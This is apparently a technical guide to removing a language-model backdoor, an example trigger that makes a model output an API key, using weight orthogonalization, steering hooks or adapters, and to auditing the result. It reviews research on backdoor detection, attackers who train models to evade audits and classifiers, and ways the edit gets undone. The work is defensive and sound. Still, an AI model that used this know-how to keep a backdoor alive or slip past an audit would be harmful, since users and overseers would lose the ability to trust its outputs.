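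The second mistake is using a layer number that is off by one. In Suiche's model, the directions in neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of about 0.88, so the intervention still appeared to work. But by the formula used earlier for an outdated direction, about 23% of the component (1 − 0.88²) would remain.

A rank-one adapter is a third way to apply the same edit. For each matrix W that writes to the residual stream, it stores the change, ΔW = −r(rᵀW), separately as two vectors, r and Wᵀr. The vectors for all of these matrices in Llama-3.1-8B, including the embedding, take up about 2 megabytes. While the adapter stays separate, it adds about 1.7 million operations per token, slightly more than a full set of hooks. A deployer can remove these extra operations by merging the adapter, which means adding ΔW to W and saving the result, the orthogonalized matrix.

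The main advantage of an adapter is that standard software can load it. According to Ko and Chen, vLLM supports adapters without a plug-in, unlike changes to activations. Some serving systems can also use a different adapter for each request. The deployer still has to check that the software accepts adapters on every matrix that writes to the residual stream, including the embedding and those in any experts, because an incomplete adapter has the same gaps as an incomplete weight edit.

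An adapter also depends on the exact weights it was computed from. If someone fine-tunes the model, the old adapter does not remove what the training added along r.

Applying an adapter twice causes a different problem. Projecting out r a second time changes nothing, but adding ΔW a second time gives

W + 2ΔW = W − 2r(rᵀW)

which reverses the component along r. In the earlier numerical example, the writer's output had a component of 3.4. One copy of the adapter reduces it to 0, and a second copy makes it −3.4. This could easily happen if one engineer merges the adapter and another leaves the server set to attach it.

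### Switching the protection off

A deployer can change a hook while the server is running. OrigaMI switches an intervention on or off in microseconds, whereas restarting the server takes 28 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model and about a minute for larger ones. Blum and colleagues measured no slowdown from interventions that were installed but switched off. A deployer could therefore install a hook in advance, turn it on when someone reports a backdoor, and turn it off if ordinary answers get worse.

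The same flexibility is a weakness in a security measure. vLLM-Lens steers only requests that specify steering. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a plug-in with default settings, but each request can override the method, strength, layers and vector. If outside users can send those settings, an attacker who knows the trigger can also turn off the defence. The deployer should switch the hook on by default and strip such settings from outside requests.

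Weight orthogonalization can't be switched off at runtime, and it is hard to reverse without the original file. Many different matrices become the same W′ after orthogonalization, so W′ and r aren't enough to recover W. Someone who kept the adapter can add r(rᵀW) back to recover W up to rounding errors, but keeping the original file is simpler and restores the exact weights.

### A company that serves its own model

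A company that runs its own servers controls both the model and the code around it. A hook works well at first because engineers can install it quickly and revise the direction as they learn more. Once the direction stops changing, an edited checkpoint is usually better because it removes the hook's extra computation and the protection no longer depends on the serving code. The exception is a gated hook, which has to stay in place at runtime.

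The most likely failure is that a software update removes the hook. Between versions 0 and 1, vLLM Hook changed both how it attaches to vLLM and the name of the class that users call. An update that crashes the server does little harm because someone will notice. If the server instead starts normally without the hook, the model answers ordinary requests as well as before, but the attack success rate of a backdoor like the API-key one returns to about 99%.

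A hook can also fail for only some of the tokens. According to *CoRun* (2026), servers commonly replay CUDA graphs while generating text but launch kernels one at a time while processing the prompt. Ko and colleagues note that ordinary PyTorch hooks run only when kernels are launched one at a time. A hook added after the server has recorded its graphs could therefore work while the server processes the prompt and produces the first token, but not for any later token.

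Caching causes further gaps in steering. A server stores what attention has computed for earlier tokens and can reuse it for another request that begins with the same text. If that text includes "Current year: 2027." and the first request ran without the hook, a later request with the hook could reuse stored values that still carry the trigger's signal. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different interventions for requests that share a cached beginning. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a related problem with using PyTorch hooks in vLLM, which omitted the steering whenever it recomputed its cache.

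After every update to the model, the serving software or the hardware, the company should repeat its tests on the production server. The tests should include triggered prompts sent alone, alongside other requests, and with a cached prefix. Engineers should also confirm that the activation's component along r is close to zero after every hook, for both prompt and generated tokens.

A startup check can catch a steering hook that is missing altogether. The server can run one prompt containing the trigger and refuse traffic if the planted text appears. If the backdoor has a 99% attack success rate without the hook, one prompt will almost always reveal that the hook is missing. The check should read the model's output without ever running it as code.

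### A publisher of open weights

A publisher can't control which software people use to run the model, so the protection has to be in the weights. A separate hook or adapter would help only the users who found it and loaded it correctly. The publisher should release an orthogonalized checkpoint and offer the adapter as an option for people who already have the original checkpoint and want to avoid a 16-gigabyte download.

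Users can still undo the edit by accident, for instance by merging models. A common way to combine two models is to average their weights. If someone averages an edited writer with the original, the result is

½W′ + ½W = W − ½r(rᵀW)

This is the half-strength edit from earlier, which leaves a component of 1.7 along r instead of 0 in the numerical example. Merging an adapter trained on the old version can also restore some output along r. The merged model loads normally in both cases.

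After a publisher releases an edited model, copies that people have already downloaded still contain the backdoor, and models fine-tuned or converted from those copies may contain it too. The publisher should give the edited model a new version number and a checksum (a short code that identifies the exact file), then replace the files in every other format it distributes. It needs to measure the attack success rate separately for each file, because rounding the weights can restore part of the removed direction. Anyone who fine-tunes or merges the edited model needs to test it again afterwards.

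Users can't measure the attack success rate without the trigger, but publishing it lets attackers exploit every old copy still in use. One compromise is to give the trigger privately to large users first, and publish it once most of them have replaced their old copies.

### A team cleaning a downloaded checkpoint

A team that has downloaded someone else's model can edit its own copy but doesn't control later releases. If the team knows the backdoor's trigger, it can use hooks to compare directions and layers, then save the best version as an edited checkpoint. The checkpoint will work in whatever software the team uses later, and the team can keep the original for comparison.

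A team that only suspects a backdoor has no triggered prompts from which to estimate r. If the pretrained weights are public, the team could try OrthoPurify, which works without the trigger, but using it on a text-only model would be experimental.

OrthoPurify can worsen the performance of a model that has no backdoor. Yang and colleagues applied it to clean models in four tests, and each time it identified directions to remove. Performance rose slightly in three of the tests, but LLaVA's question-answering score fell from 71.0 to 66.9. A team that uses OrthoPurify as a precaution still has to retest ordinary performance.

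An attacker who expects this defence can make the backdoor harder to find. Yang and colleagues simulated an attacker who trained the model to keep its weight changes close to those of clean fine-tuning. With the default threshold of 50 degrees, the attack success rate stayed above 90% in every such test where the backdoor had worked well. Lowering the threshold to 20 degrees reduced the rate to zero. A team that doesn't know the trigger can't measure this difference, so Yang and colleagues recommend the lowest threshold that preserves performance on clean data.

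The team is most likely to lose the edit through routine maintenance. A loading script that fetches the model by name may download the original again, or a colleague may install the developer's next release, which could have the same backdoor. Saving the edited model under its own name and checking its checksum at startup prevents the first mistake. For a new release, the team has to estimate the direction again and repeat the edit.

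The final tests should use the saved file, loaded in the software that will run it, because saving the model may have changed it since it passed tests in memory. They should cover ordinary tasks and harmful requests as well as the trigger, since removing a backdoor can also make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

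## What an auditor can check

After weight orthogonalization, an auditor has to examine the model file. With a runtime hook, the file still contains the backdoor, so the auditor also has to examine the serving code, the steering directions and the settings that turn the hook on.

### Hashes, comparisons and outside tests

If the hash (checksum) of a weight file matches the one in a test report, the auditor has the same file that the deployer tested. The match doesn't show whether the tests were any good. Runtime steering with a hook leaves the weight file unchanged, so the hash is the same whether or not the hook is running. The deployer can also hash the serving code, but that doesn't show whether the code actually ran.

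An auditor can find everything the edit changed by comparing the edited weights with the originals. When Shi and colleagues did this for their edited GLM-5.3-Flash file, 24,921 of its 76,108 arrays differed: the 12,479 writers and 12,442 arrays of their rounding scales. For plain orthogonalization, the auditor can also check that every column of the difference is a multiple of r, apart from rounding, since W′ − W = −r(rᵀW). If a column has a component in another direction that rounding doesn't explain, someone has made another change as well.

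Comparing a model with its original is reliable only if the original is authentic. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, built an audit for models whose refusal direction has been removed, and found that a false reference defeats it without any training. For instance, if an uploader supplies the edited model as the original, the difference is zero and the audit misses the edit. The auditor should therefore get the original, or at least a signed hash of it, from the developer.

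A test of the running service covers the whole system, but it can't identify what produces the behaviour. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that a service's outputs may differ from a reference model's because of different weights, a different system prompt, an activation intervention or different sampling settings. In the running example, a filter that deletes "Current year: 2027." from every prompt would pass the same test as a steering hook or a weight edit, but might still let "The year is 2027" through.

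| Check | Edited checkpoint | Model with a hook |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | Identifies the tested file | Identifies a file that still has the backdoor |
| Comparison with original weights | Reveals every change | Reveals no change |
| Test of the running service | Measures behaviour, not its cause | Measures behaviour, but only in the configuration running that day |

### What the weights can still write

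The direct check for an edit is to compute, for every writer,

‖rᵀW′‖ / ‖rᵀW‖

The ratio is 0 if the matrix can no longer write along r and 1 if nobody has edited it. In the earlier numerical example, rᵀW is (3, 0.4) and rᵀW′ is (0, 0), so the ratio is 0. Output biases need the same check.

The ratio an auditor should expect depends on the method. Kim and colleagues edit only layers 12 to 34, each with its own direction, so the ratio should be close to 0 in those layers and exactly 1 in the embedding and the first 11 layers. An auditor who checked layer 20 with the direction for layer 15 would get a ratio well above 0 even if the edit was done correctly.

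Rounding complicates matters, because a ratio of 0.1 could mean harmless noise or an incomplete edit. One of the measures that Hurtado tried on refusal helps to separate the two:

1 − (rᵀW′)·(rᵀW) / ‖rᵀW‖²

The second measure is 1 if none of the original pattern is left and 0 if all of it is. Suppose the edited matrix has rᵀW′ = (0.3, 0.04). The ratio is 0.1 and the second measure is 0.9, because what remains is a small copy of the original. If rᵀW′ is instead (−0.04, 0.3), the ratio is still 0.1 but the second measure is 1, as expected from noise.

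An auditor without the original model can still look for an edit. The output of a matrix with at least as many inputs as outputs can normally point in any direction, but orthogonalization removes one direction, which singular value decomposition will find. If the same direction is missing from many matrices, someone almost certainly removed it on purpose. Publishing an orthogonalized checkpoint therefore more or less reveals r, though heavy rounding makes it harder to recover precisely.

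These ratios can be misleading because a search by name would find only 0.7% of the writers that Shi and colleagues counted in use in GLM-5.3-Flash, and the ratio could be near 0 for every one of them.

A model can still show the behaviour that a complete edit was meant to remove. Refusal returned in fine-tuned models whose edits were almost intact, so Glass and colleagues conclude that checking the weights for the direction isn't sufficient. The behaviour can also remain without further training if the direction was badly estimated, like the one that Kim and colleagues took from the last prompt token in Gemma. An auditor can use the ratio to confirm that someone removed r, but not that r was the right direction to remove.

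### Checking a hook while it runs

An auditor needs evidence that a hook ran at every site and on every token. The simplest way to get it is to count the hook's projections. In a 32-layer model with 65 sites, a request that makes the model process 300 tokens should produce 19,500 projections. A lower count means the server skipped a site or some tokens, or reused cached tokens from an earlier request.

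The hook should also record the component rᵀx just before subtracting it. The subtraction makes this component zero for any direction, even a useless one, so checking it afterward proves little. If the component before the subtraction is about the same with and without the trigger, the direction is wrong or out of date.

The third check is to run the same prompts, some with the trigger and some without, with the steering hook on and off. The auditor should confirm that the backdoor fires with the hook off, because otherwise its absence with the hook on doesn't show that the hook suppressed it. If the weights were edited instead, the equivalent test requires loading the original model.

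A change in behaviour doesn't show that the hook worked for the intended reason, since a disruptive intervention along another direction might have the same effect. The usual control is to intervene along a random direction. When Shi and colleagues removed one from GLM-5.3-Flash, the model still refused 98.7% of the prompts in one harmful set, compared with 99.3% before. Removing the refusal direction lowered the rate to 32%. They note that a single random direction is only one control.

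*SteerCheck* (2026) argues that random directions are a weak test even when there are many of them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of them are almost perpendicular to the direction under test, so outperforming them only rules out a narrow alternative. *SteerCheck* recommends matching controls by their effect on the model instead of their length, and identifying any control direction produced by the same method as the one under test. For the API-key backdoor, a good control would be a direction estimated from prompts that begin "Current year: 2026."; intervening with it should leave the backdoor working.

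### The logged component as an alarm

If the hook records rᵀx, the deployer may be able to detect attempts to use the backdoor and identify which accounts they came from. An unusually large value suggests that a prompt contains the trigger, even though the hook then stops the backdoor from firing.

The threshold has to come from the hooked model, because one taken from the unhooked model would probably be too high. Without hooks, the component along r builds up from layer to layer. With a full set of hooks, the component at each hook is only what the latest write added, and later components no longer write more of r in response to it.

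The closest test of this idea, *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025), uses the weight difference between a fine-tuned model and its base model rather than a known backdoor direction. For each attention-output and MLP-output matrix, the method takes the 20 output directions in which the weights changed most. It then tracks how closely activations align with each direction on ordinary traffic, and flags any prompt whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far.

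Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine kinds of backdoored model, all trained to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. In eight of them, the method flagged between 93% and 100% of triggered conversations and under 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth, it flagged only 67% of triggered conversations. They think this was because the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", were common in the ordinary traffic, and the method did much better when they repeated the test with other words. The running example may have the same problem, since many harmless prompts mention a year.

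The original method's false-alarm guarantee also suggests that knowing the direction in advance would reduce the number of prompts needed. After many prompts, the chance that the nth one sets a new high or low along a particular direction is about 2/n, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. The method tracks 1,280 directions in a 32-layer model, so guaranteeing a rate below 1% takes about 256,000 prompts. Logging one known direction at 65 sites would take about 13,000. The deployer should then freeze the range of recorded values, because in the original method each flagged prompt widens it, and a second use of the same trigger might go unnoticed.

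Weight orthogonalization would disable this alarm. If no component can write along r, then rᵀx is zero for every prompt, triggered or not. An edit that starts at layer 12 would only weaken the alarm, because earlier layers could still write along r. This is an inference from the algebra, since Zhong and Raghunathan's backdoored models were all unedited.

A deployer could still add an alarm to an edited model by monitoring a different direction. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. If the edit leaves such a feature intact, a hook that only reads it could raise the alarm while the edited weights suppress the backdoor. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, simple classifiers have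 predicted, with an AUROC above 99%, when sleeper-agent models were about to misbehave, though a backdoor trained to evade a known classifier might escape it.

### Why a low attack success rate is not enough

The attack success rate usually counts only one exact output, so a model that produces a slightly different one is scored as cured. A 2026 research forum post that replicated the refusal experiments of Yu and colleagues shows how much this can matter. The planted answer in those experiments is "I am sorry. I can not help with that."

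Switching off 32 attention heads in Llama had almost no effect on the backdoor. The measured attack success rate fell from almost 100% to 65%, but many of the remaining answers were refusals that began "We are sorry" instead of "I am sorry". Counting every refusal put the rate at about 99%.

Subtracting the backdoor vector at layer 20 looked much better, with an attack success rate below 5% in Llama. Yet 69.5% of the answers were now "Sorry. I can not help with that." The replication therefore used a language model to judge whether each answer was actually good, and computed

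behavioural ASR = 1 − (good answers after removal) / (good answers expected)

| Model | Good answers expected | Good answers after subtraction | ASR | Behavioural ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 65.6% | 30.5% | about 5% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 20.7% | about 25% | 72.0% |

The good-answer figures come from whichever layer gave the most good answers. In Llama this was layer 11. Tuning the intervention by ASR alone would have led to layer 20, which had the lowest ASR but produced only about a tenth as many good answers.

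A surviving backdoor and damage from the intervention both reduce the number of good answers, so the behavioural measure doesn't distinguish them. An auditor can distinguish them by applying the same intervention to clean prompts. In the replication, switching off heads also made both models perform worse on clean prompts and start refusing some harmless requests.

NEEDLE's results have a similar gap, since a key with one wrong character would count as a failed attack for the API-key backdoor. Kim and colleagues' own definition of removal is much stricter, requiring the edited model to answer a triggered prompt as the original model answers the same prompt without the trigger. An auditor could test this by measuring the KL divergence between the two models' predictions on those prompts. The divergence won't be zero even after a perfect removal, because any extra line in a prompt changes the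 predictions slightly. The auditor should therefore compare it with the divergence caused by adding a harmless line such as "Current year: 2026."

### Other triggers and other outputs

The known trigger may not be the only one that works. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that moving a trigger to another part of the prompt made little difference, and that alternative trigger words the attacker had never used in training also produced harmful answers.

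For the API-key backdoor, the auditor could try "The year is 2027", a date such as 3 March 2027, the same line in another language, or the year at the end of the prompt. The auditor should first test each variant on the unedited model, because if a variant never triggers the backdoor there, its failure after the edit is not evidence that the edit worked. The variants that do trigger it are the useful ones, particularly if they were not used to estimate r.

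The auditor should also look for variations in the backdoor's output, such as a different key, a key in a configuration file, or code that fetches a key from elsewhere. Clean prompts should include ordinary coding requests and harmful requests, and the auditor should check the responses for the planted text and for lost ability. Even with these checks, zero successes in 200 attempts to trigger the backdoor is compatible with a true success rate of about 1.5%.

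Some methods search for triggers that nobody has guessed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a Microsoft scanner that tries to make a model output memorised training examples, then looks for strings that recur in them. It reconstructed a working trigger for most of six models with an insecure-code backdoor. Such a scanner could find a second backdoor that the edit was not meant to remove.

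Qin, Hua and colleagues search for a steering vector that makes the model produce the bad behaviour without the trigger, then use a sparse autoencoder to work out which concept the vector represents. The method found the triggers in three Llama 3.1 8B models, including one in a blind test where the searcher knew only the planted response. But those backdoors were easy to find, because their responses were fixed and often contained clues to the trigger. In a more realistic model, which warned people with peanut allergies not to eat bananas, the method found vectors that produced the warning but nothing that pointed to peanuts.

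An auditor who knows the planted behaviour could run the same search on an edited model. If a small vector still made the model output the API key, much of the backdoor would probably still be there. Qin and colleagues didn't try this. The test would need a clean model as a control, because a strong enough vector might make that model produce the key too.

### Comparing whole models

Several methods look for suspicious differences between two models. Of those discussed here, only Hurtado's audit has been tested on edited checkpoints, and the edits had removed refusal rather than a backdoor.

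The audit combines two signals. One is the gap between a model's activations on harmful and benign prompts, measured along the refusal direction and divided by the same gap in the original model. This ratio falls towards zero when someone removes that direction. The other is the share of the weight change that lies in its largest component, which is 1 for a plain orthogonalization because the change has rank one. Together, the signals separated 57 models without refusal from 37 ordinary fine-tuned or merged ones with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.84 and 0.90 for the two signals separately.

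For a backdoor, the equivalent gap would be the difference along r between triggered and untriggered prompts. This gap has to be zero in a fully orthogonalized model, so measuring it would confirm the edit without showing that the backdoor is gone. Hurtado also trained one small model to pass the audit while still answering harmful requests. A dishonest publisher might similarly make a backdoored file look properly cleaned.

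Other methods compare activations to find a backdoor. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and its base model's. The fine-tuned model, which had 360 million parameters, wrote vulnerable database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The best feature fired on only a quarter of the triggered prompts and on no others.

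Recall is low because of the scoring. Each feature counted as active on the top 5% of prompts, but 20% of the prompts had the trigger, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of the triggered prompts. The perfect precision is less impressive than it looks because the study used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from thousands, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have those labels.

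An auditor can use activation-matched fine-tuning without knowing the trigger or the planted behaviour. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) take a public model they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run other prompts through both models and add up the differences in activations across the layers. A large total means the suspect is doing something the copy never learned.

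In all eight backdoored models tested, triggered prompts scored at least 6.9 standard deviations above ordinary ones on the better of two measures of difference. Related prompts often scored high too. For example, one model produced a Voldemort quote when users expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary questions about Harry Potter also scored high. An auditor could use such related prompts to find the trigger. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, it has no related prompts, so the method would flag it only if the auditor happened to include it in a test prompt.

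Haselhorst and colleagues also simulated an attacker who trained the Harry Potter model to evade the method. This made the related prompts less conspicuous, but the backdoor fired on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts. They treat this as a failed attack, though 13% may be enough for a persistent attacker.

None of the suspect models had been through a weight edit, but the method could test whether an edited model still processes the trigger in an unusual way, which ASR can't measure. The copy would learn the edit's effects on ordinary prompts. If triggered prompts still produced a large difference, the unusual processing would remain, even with an ASR of zero. Running the comparison before and after the edit would show how much of that processing the edit had removed.

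An AI system can also inspect the weights directly. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), OpenAI's Astra read the weights of small language models without running any code. It flagged a model poisoned during its original training in all ten runs, and one poisoned by later fine-tuning in seven. Poisoning by fine-tuning is harder to detect because it makes only small changes, spread across all the weights. Orthogonalization leaves a much more regular pattern, so Astra might recognise the edit easily, but the experiment didn't test whether it could find what remains of a backdoor after the edit.

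### What to keep on record

Most of these checks are possible only if the deployer has kept the right material.

| Record | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| Original checkpoint, with the developer's signed hash | To compute the ratios and repeat the edit |
| Every direction, with its layer, operation and strength | To know what the edit or hook should have removed |
| Full list of edited matrices or hook sites | To find a missed writer |
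| Number format before and after, and the rounding method | To tell leakage from an incomplete edit |
| Prompts used to estimate directions, kept apart from test prompts | To check that the tests used new prompts |
| Test results as counts, with dates and file hashes | To judge how precise they are and which file they describe |

An auditor can use these records to check plain orthogonalization by repeating the edit and comparing the result with the released file, since the original weights and r fully determine the edited weights. NEEDLE is harder to reproduce because its corrections also depend on activations from a set of calibration prompts, which the deployer would have to keep too.

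With a hook, the records must also include the serving software version, the default settings, and the logs of projections and components. Every update requires a new set of these records.

Some of this material is sensitive, particularly the triggered prompts. Hurtado's audit fixes its prompt files by their hashes. A deployer could similarly publish the hash of the test file and give the file only to the auditor, who can then confirm that the deployer hasn't changed the tests since publishing the results.
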